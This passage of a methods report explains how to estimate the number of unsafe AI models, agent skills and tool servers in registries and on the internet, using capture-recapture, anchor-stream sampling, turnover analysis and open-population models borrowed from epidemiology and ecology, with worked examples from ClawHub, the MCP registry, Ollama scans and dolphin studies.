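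An AI marketplace could make this estimate without the power law because it has download counts for every listing. If one in 1,000 downloaders of an unsafe model reports it, an unsafe model with 1,000 downloads has a 63% chance of receiving at least one report. One with 50 downloads has about a 5% chance, so each reported model represents about 20 unsafe models with that many downloads.

The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes all unsafe models are equally likely to draw complaints. Someone who installs a skill that steals passwords may report it, but people who download an uncensored model usually want it to be uncensored. If nobody reports such models, the estimate leaves them out.

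### Using a random sample as one of the lists

In *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoid dependence between lists by designing one list themselves. Their example is a retirement community that offers voluntary tests for COVID-19. People with symptoms are more likely to come forward, so the voluntary results overestimate the infection rate. After the voluntary testing closes, staff test a random sample of residents, which Lyles and colleagues call the "anchor stream".

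The random draw does not depend on who volunteered, so the two lists are independent by design. It also gives every resident a known chance of selection, including those who would never have volunteered.

A marketplace audit could work in the same way. Suppose a catalogue has 100,000 models, of which users and scanners have flagged 1,000. Reviewers test all the flagged models and confirm that 300 are unsafe. The auditor then draws 2,000 models at random from the whole catalogue. About 20 of these will already have a flag, leaving 1,980 that do not, and tests show that 20 of the 1,980 are unsafe. The estimated total is

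300 + 99,000 × 20 / 1,980 = 1,300

The 300 is a complete count of the unsafe flagged models. The rest of the formula multiplies the 99,000 unflagged models by the unsafe rate in a sample of them, about 1%. The calculation requires no assumption about why people flagged some models. Lyles and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to estimating separate rates for people inside and outside the voluntary programme and then combining them. For an auditor, this is stratified sampling with every flagged model tested.

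The random sample should include 6 of the 300 confirmed models, which brings its estimated total to 26 unsafe models.

| Method | Estimated unsafe models | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 1,300 | ±490 |
| Chapman's formula | 1,160 | ±680 |
| Anchor stream | 1,300 | ±430 |

Chapman's formula does worst because it depends on an overlap of only six models and does not use the known size of the catalogue. The anchor stream does only modestly better than the random sample alone here because the flags covered just 300 of the 1,300 unsafe models. If they had covered 1,000, the margin would have been about ±240.

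Lyles and colleagues found larger gains in simulations of a community of 500 people, where voluntary testing caught about 55% of cases. With 5% of people infected and a random sample of 50, adding the voluntary test results to the random sample reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 14.8 cases to 9.9.

The number of unsafe models in the random sample still limits precision. To reduce the margin in the marketplace example from ±430 to ±200, the auditor would have to test about 8,800 randomly chosen models instead of 2,000.

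The auditor has to fix the list of flagged models before drawing the random sample, so that the draw cannot influence the flags. Suppose the marketplace's staff learned which models were in the sample, scanned them and flagged 10 of the 20 unsafe ones. The estimate would fall from 1,300 to about 810, even though nothing had changed in the rest of the catalogue.

### When the tests make mistakes

The original design assumes that every test result is correct. Two later papers relax this assumption. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied breast cancer patients in the US state of Georgia. Hospital reports signalled which patients' cancer might have returned, but some signals were wrong. Specialists checked the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients, which let the researchers find recurrences that had produced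 no signal and estimate what share of the signals were correct.

In the marketplace example, reviewers could use the 20 flagged models that happen to be in the random sample instead of checking all 1,000. If 6 of the 20 are unsafe, the estimated precision of the flags is 30%, which again gives 300 unsafe models among those flagged. But a share based on 20 models has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, or 200 models. This raises the margin for the total to about ±480, almost as wide as for the random sample alone. Checking another 200 flagged models at random would reverse most of this increase.

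The same paper explains how to use several existing lists. The researcher merges them into one list of every case that appears on any of them, and treats the random sample as the second list. It does not matter how strongly the original lists depend on each other. An auditor could therefore combine user reports, scanner flags and researchers' collections without modelling how they are related.

*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also allows for errors in the random sample. It corrects the results in each group using the sensitivity and specificity of the test, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction. In one simulated example, 100 of 1,000 people were infected. The voluntary test had a sensitivity of 63%, and the test used on a random sample of 100 people had a sensitivity of 94%. The random sample alone gave an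 estimate of 117 cases (95% interval 55 to 180), and adding the voluntary results gave 112 (63 to 160).

When unsafe models are rare, the estimate again depends heavily on specificity. If the auditor's test has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, it should flag about 28 of the 1,980 unflagged models in the random sample, including 10 false alarms. Correcting for these error rates gives the true figure of 1,000 unsafe models outside the flagged group. If the auditor wrongly believes that specificity is 99%, the corrected figure is about 450. Having people review all 28 models would remove the false alarms with little work. The auditor would then need to correct only for the 10% of unsafe models that the test misses.

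### The need for a complete frame

The anchor stream requires a full list of the population, and nearly everyone selected has to be available for testing. A retirement community can meet both conditions. A public model hub can meet the first, because its catalogue is a full list, but many of the models may be impossible to test. If 198 of the 1,980 sampled unflagged models would not run and 18 of the others were unsafe, the number of unsafe models outside the flagged group could be anywhere from 900, if the untested models are all safe, to 10,800, if they are all unsafe.

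The design also provides no information about models outside the catalogue, such as those in private repositories or on self-hosted endpoints. For these, an auditor may have only overlapping lists and not know how inclusion on one list affects the chance of inclusion on another. The estimate will then be no more reliable than the auditor's assumption about that dependence.

One possible sampling frame for self-hosted models is the set of public internet addresses. IPv4, the older but still widely used addressing system, has roughly 3.7 billion of them. One search found 320,102 services in April 2025, or about one for every 11,600 addresses if each had its own. A random sample of a million addresses should therefore contain about 86 of these services, along with some that the search missed. The auditor would have to check every port on each address to find services that operators had moved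 off the default port. The sample would still miss services that respond only to a particular hostname and those that use only the newer IPv6 system, which has far too many addresses to sample this way.

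## What turnover does to an estimate

A random sample describes a population on the day it is drawn, and public AI deployments can change a great deal by the next day. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the IPv4 internet every day for the year ending 13 February 2026, looking for machines that answered as Ollama, the program for serving language models. They found 16,059 live addresses on the last day and 152,137 different addresses over the year. Of the yearly total, 26.4% answered on only one day and 10.3% answered on at least 90 days.

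An auditor could describe the safety of these servers in several ways. Prevalence on a day is the unsafe share of the addresses live that day. Prevalence over a period is the unsafe share of all addresses live at any time during that period. The arrival rate is the number of new unsafe addresses per day, which epidemiologists would call incidence.

These measures weight short-lived addresses very differently. Addresses seen on only one day made up a quarter of the year's total but only about 110 of the 13,254 addresses live on an average day, or 0.8%. Addresses seen on at least 90 days made up a tenth of the year's total but at least two fifths of the addresses live on an average day.

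Short-lived and long-lived addresses also tend to have different hosts. Large cloud platforms ran 27.3% of the one-day addresses but 5.2% of those seen on more than 180 days. Companies that rent out virtual servers ran 3.8% of the one-day addresses and 20.7% of the long-lived ones. If safety differs between these hosts, prevalence over the year will differ from prevalence on a single day, even if no server changes its settings.

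### An address is not a deployment

Xu and colleagues counted addresses, which are only a rough guide to deployments. A home server that gets a new address from its internet provider every week would look like 52 short-lived deployments over a year. A cloud company can also pass an address from one customer to another, which makes two deployments look like one.

In the scan, an average of 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared each day, about 6% of the live population. But only 141,664 addresses appeared for the first time after the opening day, or about 390 a day. So about half of the daily arrivals must have been addresses the scan had already seen, such as those of machines that had been off for a while.

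Listings have a similar problem. When an attacker republishes a deleted skill under a new author name, the registry gains a listing but users face the same skill as before.

### Stock, arrivals and lifetime

Suppose *A* listings arrive each day and stay for an average of *L* days. Over a long period of *T* days, *A* × *T* listings arrive, and together they are live for about *A* × *T* × *L* listing-days. Dividing by *T* gives the average number live on any one day:

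stock = *A* × *L*

This is Little's law, which John Little proved for queues in 1961. It assumes that arrivals and departures roughly balance. Only the average lifetime matters, not how lifetimes vary around it.

For the Ollama addresses, dividing the average stock of 13,254 by 775 arrivals a day gives an average unbroken spell of about 17 days. Addresses answered on an average of about 32 days in total, so they must have averaged nearly two spells each. A minority of long-lived addresses pulls the 32-day average up, and the median address answered on only five days.

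The relation implies that when unsafe listings leave sooner than safe ones, they make up a smaller share of current listings than of new ones. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 new listings a day, 100 of them unsafe. Moderators remove the unsafe listings after 3 days, while safe ones stay for 300. The marketplace then holds 100 × 3 = 300 unsafe listings and 900 × 300 = 270,000 safe ones, so about 0.1% of its current listings are unsafe, compared with 10% of new ones.

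| Measure | Unsafe listings | All listings | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one day | 300 | 270,300 | 0.11% |
| Over 30 days | 3,300 | 300,300 | 1.1% |
| Over a year | 36,800 | 635,300 | 5.8% |
| Among new arrivals | 100 a day | 1,000 a day | 10% |

All four shares describe the same marketplace. Someone who picks a listing at random from the catalogue has about a 1 in 900 chance of getting an unsafe one, while someone who installs a listing on the day it appears has a 1 in 10 chance.

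Unsafe deployments can also outlast safe ones. On 21 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 464 internet-facing tool servers and rated 41 of them critical. Three days later, 193 of the 464 (41.6%) no longer answered, but only 9 of the 41 critical servers (22%) had stopped answering. When unsafe deployments last longer, they make up a larger share of the deployments running on any one day than of new deployments. Some of the 193 may still have been running, since the number of servers Padilla could confirm varied widely between scans.

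### What a snapshot reveals about moderation

In the invented marketplace, one upload in ten is unsafe, but fast removal keeps the prevalence of unsafe listings at 0.11%. A reader who saw only the prevalence could easily conclude that few people upload unsafe listings.

A snapshot can't separate the upload rate from the removal time. If attackers double their uploads to 200 a day and moderators halve the removal time to 1.5 days, the marketplace still holds 300 unsafe listings and prevalence stays at 0.11%. If uploads stay at 100 a day but moderators take six days to remove each listing, prevalence doubles to 0.22%.

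An auditor who knows the average lifetimes can calculate the unsafe share of arrivals from the snapshot, but the result depends heavily on those lifetimes. Using the correct average lifetime of 3 days for unsafe listings gives 10%, while mistakenly using 6 days gives 5.3%.

A better method is to sample new listings, test them on the day they appear and check daily whether they are still there. This measures both the unsafe share of arrivals and the time to removal. It also finds more unsafe listings, since 1,000 new listings would include about 100 unsafe ones, while 1,000 from the whole catalogue would include about one. The time to removal also matters to users, because copies they have installed can remain after the listing is gone.

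Removal can be very uneven. The agent-skill registry ClawHub removed malicious skills from two large campaigns much more thoroughly than it removed the rest. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analysed a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills dated 20 April 2026 and confirmed 627 as malicious. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry's records. The two publishers behind the large campaigns had uploaded 552 of the malicious skills, and none of those remained, compared with 23 of the other 75.

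Those figures do not show how long removal took. The April snapshot is larger than a full crawl from two months later, even though the registry was growing, so the snapshot may include skills that ClawHub had already removed by April.

### Why a slow crawl mixes populations

Even a snapshot takes time to test. Suppose an auditor downloads the invented marketplace's catalogue and spends the next 30 days testing its listings in random order. The 300 unsafe listings will stay up for another day and a half on average, so only about 5% of them will still be there when the auditor reaches them, compared with about 95% of the safe listings. About 0.006% of the listings the auditor manages to test will be unsafe, roughly a twentieth of the true share.

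Saving the files at the same time as the catalogue avoids this problem for skills and downloadable models. It also protects the audit if the registry later closes a data source. During Xiong and Zhang's study of ClawHub, the public archive of skill files went offline and the registry stopped supplying the text of comments.

An auditor can't save a hosted model in this way, because it runs on someone else's machine. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked 15 hosted models that its researchers had named in a study in May and June. By 17 August ten of them were gone, so nobody could repeat the tests on those models.

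Crawls that add new finds to an old list create a different mixture. Padilla's total of 640 tool servers combines four scans over nine days, but no single scan confirmed more than 464 servers. If an auditor of the invented marketplace kept adding listings for a year and never removed the dead ones, the unsafe share of the list would rise from 0.11% towards 5.8% with no change in the marketplace itself.

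### Growth and survival on ClawHub

Xiong and Zhang estimate that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, 91 days later. Only 31,031 of the June listings dated from before the March cutoff. An auditor still relying on a March sample in June would have had no information about more than half of the registry.

The registry still showed 97.54% of the June listings 22 days later, on 14 July. By then it had 68,096 listings, so it had gained about 206 a day and lost about 73 a day. Dividing the number of listings by the daily gain gives an average lifetime of about 330 days, while dividing it by the daily loss gives nearly 900. The estimates differ because the registry was still growing, so neither is reliable.

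The 97.54% excludes every listing that appeared and disappeared between the two crawls. In the invented marketplace, 2,200 unsafe listings would arrive in 22 days, and only 300 of them would still be listed at the second crawl. Xiong and Zhang avoid calling the figure a survival rate because a listing can remain visible long after its author has abandoned it.

An auditor might want to predict which listings will disappear, for instance to adjust for those that vanish before testing, but download counts predicted this poorly. Xiong and Zhang used a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the listings that remained had more downloads than those that left. It was −0.19 in their March data, +0.20 in June, and −0.35 among the June listings created before the March cutoff.

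Age explains part of this. Over the 22 days, 3.3% of the listings created after the March cutoff disappeared, compared with 1.5% of the older ones. New listings have also had less time to collect downloads, so across the whole registry a low download count was partly a sign of a new listing. When Xiong and Zhang adjusted for age, listings with more downloads were less likely to remain. The March data also came from a selected part of the registry. An adjustment based on the March pattern would have gone in the wrong direction for the June registry as a whole.

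The set of popular models also changes. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,000 most-downloaded models in four snapshots between June 2022 and April 2024. About half of the list changed from one snapshot to the next, and a total of 2,535 different models appeared on it. For NPM, a long-established registry of JavaScript software, the total was only 1,127. An auditor who tests every model in the most popular band therefore has to redraw the band for each audit.

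### A verdict belongs to a version and a date

A listing can also change while keeping its name. Kraishan compared successive versions of tool servers in the official MCP registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network endpoints. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

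The most worrying change was that 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and a safety test of the old host provides no evidence about the new one.

If an auditor discarded listings that change during the audit, the registry would probably look safer than it is. In Kraishan's scan, servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding.

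Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days to find out how quickly its entries change. The median rate was 1.47% of entries a day. If every change affected an entry that had not changed before, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 36%

The actual figure was 11.9%. The same servers kept changing, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Kraishan's 51.1% is much higher because it covers up to 11 months and leaves out most servers, which had published only one version.

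New listings changed fastest. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Test results therefore go out of date sooner for a new listing than for an established one.

The MCP registry does not record what a server's tools do, so their behaviour can change while the server's entry stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) ran 18 tool servers, repeated identical requests after 24 hours and again after 22 days, and concluded that a server's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. Some variation is normal, as when a weather server reports new readings, so the study first measured how much each tool's answers varied and compared later differences with that baseline.

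Other studies have found frequent changes too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that in a set of remote tool servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks, and that later versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 agent skills and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure. These changes can affect safety because an agent acts on a skill's instructions.

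Each audit verdict should therefore include a version and a date. For files, the auditor can also store a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and retest the file when the hash changes. Bharti estimates that rechecking only the entries with altered descriptions would take about 39 checks a day, compared with about 2,700 a day to recheck all 19,000 entries every week. For hosted tools, a hash of the entry is not enough, so the auditor also has to repeat some tests on a schedule.

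An auditor should also recheck a missing listing before recording a departure. Bharti found that 885 servers disappeared from the registry at least once, but only 133 were missing at the end. In nearly all the returns, the entry was identical, which suggests that the disappearances were brief technical faults. The entry had changed in 5.5% of the returns, and in those cases the auditor should not reuse an old verdict.

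### Fresh samples, fixed panels and rotating panels

To find out whether a marketplace is becoming safer, an auditor has to sample it at least twice. One option is to draw a fresh random sample each time, so that each sample represents the marketplace on its own date, including new listings. But a difference between the two estimates may be due to chance in either draw.

A fixed panel, in which the auditor retests the same listings each time, removes much of the chance variation between samples because each listing is compared with itself. But the panel excludes new listings and shrinks as its own listings disappear. Publishers who learn that some of their listings are in the panel may also clean those up and neglect the rest.

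In a rotating panel, the auditor keeps most of the sample and replaces part of it each time. The US Current Population Survey, which measures unemployment, uses this design. Its interviewers survey each household for four months, leave it out for eight and survey it for four more, so three quarters of the planned sample stays the same from one month to the next.

A marketplace auditor can run a rotating panel by giving every listing a permanent random number between 0 and 1, computed from its identifier and a secret key. The first sample consists of all listings with numbers from 0 to 0.04. The second uses 0.01 to 0.05, which keeps three quarters of the surviving listings from the first. New listings also get numbers this way, so they enter the sample at the same 4% rate as old ones. Keeping the key secret prevents publishers from choosing identifiers that would keep their listings out of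 the sample.

### The variance of a difference

The gain from retesting depends on how many listings the two samples share. Let each sample contain *n* listings, let λ be the fraction of listings that appear in both, and let ρ be the correlation between a listing's status at the two dates. If the standard deviation *S* is the same at both dates, each estimate has variance *S*²/*n*.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Only the shared listings contribute to the covariance. There are λ*n* of them, and each adds ρ*S*²/*n*², for a total of λρ*S*²/*n*. The variance of the difference is therefore

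2*S*²(1 − λρ)/*n*

For the average of the two estimates, the covariance adds to the variance instead, which gives *S*²(1 + λρ)/(2*n*).

The table gives 95% margins, in percentage points, from these formulas for samples of 3,000 with a prevalence of 5% and a correlation ρ of 0.8. At that correlation, about four fifths of the unsafe listings are still unsafe at the second date, and about 1% of the safe ones have become unsafe. The calculation leaves out arrivals and departures of listings for now.

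| Design | Shared listings | One date | Change between dates | Average of both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0% | ±0.78 | ±1.10 | ±0.55 |
| Rotating panel | 75% | ±0.78 | ±0.70 | ±0.70 |
| Fixed panel | 100% | ±0.78 | ±0.49 | ±0.74 |

Fresh samples are best for estimating an average over time because they cover more listings, but a fixed panel is best for measuring change. Fresh samples would need about 15,000 listings each to match the panel's precision of ±0.49. Random test errors reduce the panel's advantage by lowering the correlation ρ.

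Turnover limits how much the samples can overlap. On ClawHub, listings from before the March cutoff made up 48% of the June registry, so they could make up only about that share of a representative June sample. With the same values of *n*, *S* and ρ, the margin for the change could be no smaller than about ±0.87. Keeping more of the old listings would narrow the margin, but the result would describe the older half of the registry.

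None of these designs would catch listings that appear and disappear between two sampling dates. An auditor who samples monthly still needs a separate daily sample of new listings to find unsafe ones that last only three days.

### Splitting a change into its causes

Prevalence can change because listings leave, because listings arrive or because existing ones are altered. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the prevalence at the two dates. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the prevalence at those dates among stayers, the listings present at both. Then

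*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (*s*₁ − *p*₁) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*p*₂ − *s*₂)

The term *s*₁ − *p*₁ is the effect of departures, *s*₂ − *s*₁ is the effect of alterations, and *p*₂ − *s*₂ is the effect of arrivals. Here is an invented registry that grows quickly over a summer:

| Group | Listings | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listings in June | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Stayers, as they were in June | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
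| Stayers, as they were in September | 8,000 | 280 | 3.5% |
| All listings in September | 16,000 | 760 | 4.75% |

Overall prevalence fell by only 0.25 points, because departures lowered it by 2.5 points while alterations raised it by 1 point and arrivals by 1.25. Moderators removed many unsafe listings, but publishers made other listings worse and uploaded new ones, 6% of which were unsafe. A fixed panel drawn in June would put September prevalence at 3.5%, which is too low because it excludes new arrivals.

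Two fresh samples can also provide this split if the auditor checks which listings from the first sample still exist and when those in the second sample first appeared. Only retesting the same listings shows how many stayers publishers repaired and how many they made unsafe. The net increase of 80 unsafe stayers could come from 40 repairs and 120 newly unsafe listings, or from no repairs and 80 newly unsafe listings.

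Padilla's figures allow a rough split of this kind. The share of confirmed tool servers with a critical rating rose from 8.8% (41 of 464) to 11.8% (35 of 296) in three days. If the 32 critical servers that remained kept their rating, they made up 11.8% of the 271 servers present in both scans. On that assumption, nearly the whole rise occurred because servers without a critical rating dropped out of the scan faster than those with one.

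Xu and colleagues found that turnover can also look like improvement. Ollama version 0.6.8 fixed a flaw that could expose access tokens, and the share of servers running an older version fell from 55.3% to 23.7% in seven months. The share fell mainly because old servers left and new ones arrived with newer software, rather than because operators installed the update. When the team followed individual addresses for five such flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of those with a vulnerable version later answered with a fixed one, while 30% to 65% disappeared.

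Newly arrived servers can also push the share up. Version 0.1.34, released in 2024, fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code. The proportion of servers running older versions still rose from 7.9% to 9.3% over the year, as new addresses running version 0.1.33 kept appearing.

The rate of updates may be low partly because deployments were counted by address. If an operator replaced an old cloud server with an updated one at a new address, the change would be counted as a departure and an arrival, not as an update. To tell replacements from real departures and arrivals, an auditor would need some way to recognise the same deployment at a new address.

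## How ecologists count populations that come and go

When an auditor repeatedly scans the internet for self-hosted models, some addresses respond in one scan, don't respond in the next and respond again later. A server that doesn't respond may have shut down permanently, be off temporarily, or be running but missed by the scan. Two-list capture-recapture can't distinguish these cases because it assumes a closed population, meaning one that doesn't change between scans. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that are born, die or leave between surveys, and since the 1960s they have developed models for open populations.

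The best known is the Jolly-Seber model, which George Jolly and George Seber published separately in 1965. A year earlier, Richard Cormack had published a related model that follows only marked animals. In *Introduction to the Handbook*, Manly, McDonald and Amstrup explain that following marked animals is enough to estimate survival. To estimate population size, researchers must also count the unmarked animals in each sample and assume they are as easy to catch as the marked ones.

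### A table of capture histories

A capture history is a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per sample. For a server, a 1 means the scan found it, and the "mark" is whatever the auditor uses to recognise it again, such as its address. In this invented example of four monthly scans, the history 1011 belongs to addresses that the auditor found in every scan except the second.

| First found in scan 1 | Addresses | First found later | Addresses |
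|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 8 | 0111 | 12 |
| 1110 | 12 | 0110 | 18 |
| 1101 | 8 | 0101 | 12 |
| 1100 | 22 | 0100 | 33 |
| 1011 | 8 | 0011 | 22 |
| 1010 | 12 | 0010 | 33 |
| 1001 | 8 | 0001 | 47 |
| 1000 | 47 | | |

These counts come from a population of 250 live addresses. Each scan finds half of them. Between scans, a fifth of the addresses close for good and 50 new ones appear. The auditor sees only the counts in the table.

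The model gives every history a probability. Let φ (phi) be the chance that a live address is still live at the next scan, which ecologists call survival, and let *p* be the chance that a scan finds a live address. For an address found in scan 1, the rest of the history 1011 has the probability

φ₁ × (1 − *p*₂) × φ₂ × *p*₃ × φ₃ × *p*₄

The address survived to scan 2, which missed it, then survived to scan 3, and so on. With φ at 80% and *p* at 50%, the probability of this history is 6.4%, or 8 of the 125 addresses found in scan 1. A zero at the end of a history is harder to interpret. An address with the history 1110 may have closed after scan 3 (a 20% chance), or it may have stayed live but been missed by scan 4 (a 40% chance).

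### The calculation by hand

Software finds the values of φ and *p* that make the whole table most probable. In a case this simple, the auditor can get the same answer by hand.

Scan 2 found 125 addresses, including 50 that scan 1 had already found. To calculate a capture probability from this, the auditor needs to know how many of the addresses from scan 1 were still live at scan 2. At least 78 were: the 50 that scan 2 found, and 28 that it missed but a later scan found (histories 1011, 1010 and 1001). Some others were live at scan 2, but neither it nor any later scan found them.

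The auditor can estimate their number from the 125 addresses in scan 2, which were certainly live at that time. Later scans found 70 of them again, or 56%. If the addresses that scan 2 missed reappear at the same rate, the 28 are 56% of the total missed, so the total is 50. In symbols, the number of marked addresses still live is

*M* = *m* + *R* × *z* / *r*

where *m* is the number of marked addresses in the scan, *R* is everything the scan found, *r* is the part of *R* that later scans found again, and *z* is the number of marked addresses that this scan missed but a later one found. Here *M* is 50 + 125 × 28 / 70 = 100.

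The other estimates for scan 2 follow directly:

- capture probability: 50 / 100 = 50%
- live addresses: 125 / 0.5 = 250
- survival from scan 1 to scan 2: 100 / 125 = 80%

For scan 3, *M* is 70 + 125 × 28 / 50 = 140, which again gives a capture probability of 50% and a population of 250. After scan 2, the auditor knew of an estimated 175 live addresses, made up of 100 old ones and 75 new finds. An estimated 140 of these were still live at scan 3, so survival was again 80%. At that rate, about 200 of the 250 addresses live at scan 2 should have lasted until scan 3. The population was still 250, so about 50 must have arrived between the two scans.

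The first and last scans give less information. Scan 4 found 40% of the addresses that had answered scan 3, which could mean 80% survival and a 50% capture probability, or the other way round. As Manly and colleagues explain, the data determine only the product of the two. The auditor can't estimate the capture probability of scan 1 either, because no addresses had been marked before it. With four scans, the auditor can therefore estimate population size only at scans 2 and 3, and the number of arrivals only between them.

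### Why leaving looks like dying

An animal that moves away for good and an animal that dies both have capture histories that end in zeros. Ecologists therefore call φ, the survival rate estimated from these histories, "apparent survival". Colorado State University's *Program MARK*, the guide to a widely used program for these models, gives it as φ = *S*(1 − *E*), where *S* is true survival and *E* is the chance of emigrating.

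In the example, 80% apparent survival could mean that each month operators shut down a fifth of the servers, or that they shut down a tenth and moved a ninth of the rest to new addresses. The danger to users would differ, because a moved server is still running. It would also reappear in the table as a new arrival.

Ecologists can infer arrivals in the same way, from a run of misses at the start of an animal's capture history. *Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) gives the example of an animal that researchers miss in the first five samples and then catch repeatedly. Similarly, if each scan finds half of the live addresses, five scans in a row would miss an address that was live from the start only 3% of the time, so an address first found after five misses probably went live later.

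Differences in how easy addresses are to find affect the population estimate much more than the survival estimate. Suppose each scan finds 80% of one half of the 250 addresses and 20% of the other half. A scan still finds 125, but the calculation for scan 2 now gives a population of about 171, which is nearly a third too low, and survival of about 74%, which is only six points too low. This is the usual pattern, according to *The Robust Design*, a set of course notes from Montana State University. An auditor could therefore trust such scans more to estimate how quickly servers disappear than to estimate how many there are.

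### Counting everything that was ever present

Some decisions depend on how many servers were live at some point during a period, not on how many were live on one day. Carl Schwarz and Neil Arnason rewrote the Jolly-Seber model in 1996 to estimate this kind of total, which they called the superpopulation. Their version has one parameter for the total and a set of entry probabilities, which describe how arrivals were spread over the period.

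In the example, 250 addresses were live at scan 1 and 50 more arrived before each of the next three scans, so the superpopulation is 400. The four scans found only 302 of these addresses. Because the first and last scans are hard to interpret, an auditor would need a further assumption to estimate the superpopulation, such as that *p* was the same in every scan.

Montana State University's *Jolly-Seber models* gives a real example, a count of males arriving at a spawning site. The model estimated that 332 males used the site. About 117 were there at the first sample, and the largest later group, about 111, arrived between the second and third samples.

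The superpopulation leaves out anything that arrives and departs between two samples, as do the sampling designs for measuring change. The unsafe share of the superpopulation can also differ widely from prevalence on any one day, just as prevalence over a period can.

### Pollock's robust design

The Jolly-Seber model treats a server that is switched off in March and running again in April as live but missed in March. In 1982 Kenneth Pollock proposed a sampling plan, which he called the robust design, that can distinguish temporary absence from missed detection.

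The plan uses two time scales. Primary periods are far enough apart that the population may change between them. Each contains several secondary samples, close enough together that researchers can treat the population as closed. In an example from Montana State's notes on the design, 110 001 011 000 is the history of one animal over four primary periods with three secondary samples in each. Researchers detected the animal twice in the first period, once in the second, twice in the third and never in the fourth.

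An auditor would begin with the secondary samples. Suppose 80 servers are online during one week, and each of three scans finds half of them. About 10 servers should then be found three times, 30 twice and 30 once. If all the servers are equally easy to find, the auditor can infer from these counts, as in repeated testing, that *p* is 50% and that the scans missed another 10 servers. The chance *p*\* that at least one of the three scans finds an online server is therefore 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

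Next, the auditor reduces each primary period to a single digit, 1 if any scan found the server and 0 if none did. The history above becomes 1110. An open-population model of these shorter histories estimates survival and *p*°, the chance that at least one scan in a given period finds a surviving server, which may be online or offline during that period. Suppose *p*° is 70%.

The gap between 70% and 87.5% is due to servers that still exist but are offline. Their share, γ (gamma), is

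γ = 1 − *p*°/*p*\* = 1 − 0.70/0.875 = 20%

Of every 100 surviving servers, the week's scans found 70, missed 10 that were online, and could not find the 20 that were offline. With only one combined result per period, the Jolly-Seber model would estimate 70 / 0.70 = 100 servers. The secondary samples give an estimate of 80, the number that people could use that week.

The robust design can also estimate most of the parameters that the Jolly-Seber model cannot estimate at the start and end of a study. According to Montana State, these are half of the parameters in a four-period study. The robust design can estimate all of them if animals do not leave temporarily. For example, the secondary samples in the last period give the capture probability, so ecologists can separate it from survival.

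### Random and Markovian absence

Ecologists call an animal that leaves the study area and later returns a temporary emigrant. Its absence is random if its chance of being away does not depend on whether it was present in the previous period, and Markovian if it does. A Markovian model needs two probabilities of being away, γ″ for animals that were previously present and γ′ for animals that were previously away.

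Both patterns can keep the same number of servers offline. With random absence at 20%, an offline server has an 80% chance of being back next quarter, and the average absence lasts 1.25 quarters. If γ″ is instead 10% and γ′ is 60%, a population with 80 servers online and 20 offline keeps those totals, because 8 servers go offline each quarter and 8 return. But an offline server then has only a 40% chance of being back next quarter, and the average absence lasts 2.5 quarters.

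Whether absence is random or Markovian affects how long an auditor should wait before recording a server as gone. The simple formula for γ applies only to random absence, so an auditor dealing with Markovian absence has to fit all the histories together.

### The design in dolphin studies

Researchers often apply these models to dolphins because they can recognise many of the animals from photographs of nicks and scars on their fins. A photograph counts as a capture, and no tag is needed.

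The study closest to Pollock's plan estimated dolphin numbers off Bunbury in Western Australia. *Use of the Robust Design to Estimate Seasonal Abundance and Demographic Parameters* (Smith, Pollock and colleagues, 2013) treated 11 consecutive seasons as primary periods. Each secondary sample was one complete survey of a 120-square-kilometre area along fixed routes, and the team completed 54 surveys. Estimates ranged from 63 dolphins in winter 2007 to 139 in autumn 2009.

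Absence was Markovian, meaning that whether a dolphin was away in one season affected its chance of being away in the next. Depending on the season, 0 to 29% of the dolphins present in one season were away in the next, compared with 34% to 97% of those already away. A model without temporary absence fitted the data poorly. The study's weak point was its assumption of closure, that no dolphins joined or left the population during a season. Smith and colleagues would have preferred to finish each survey within days, but bad weather stretched some to three weeks.

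Common dolphins in New Zealand's Hauraki Gulf were a harder case. For *Challenges of implementing Mark-recapture studies on poorly marked gregarious delphinids*, Hupman, Stockin and colleagues (2018) identified 2,083 adults between 2010 and 2013, many of them from a tour boat. They rejected the robust design because it requires a sampling plan made in advance, which the tour boat could not follow, and used the superpopulation model instead.

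Even then, they reported seasonal numbers and did not consider the superpopulation figure accurate, because dolphins were born and died during the study. The model allows for births and deaths, so these need not bias a count of every dolphin that visited. But that count includes dolphins that died before others arrived, so it is not the population's size at any one time.

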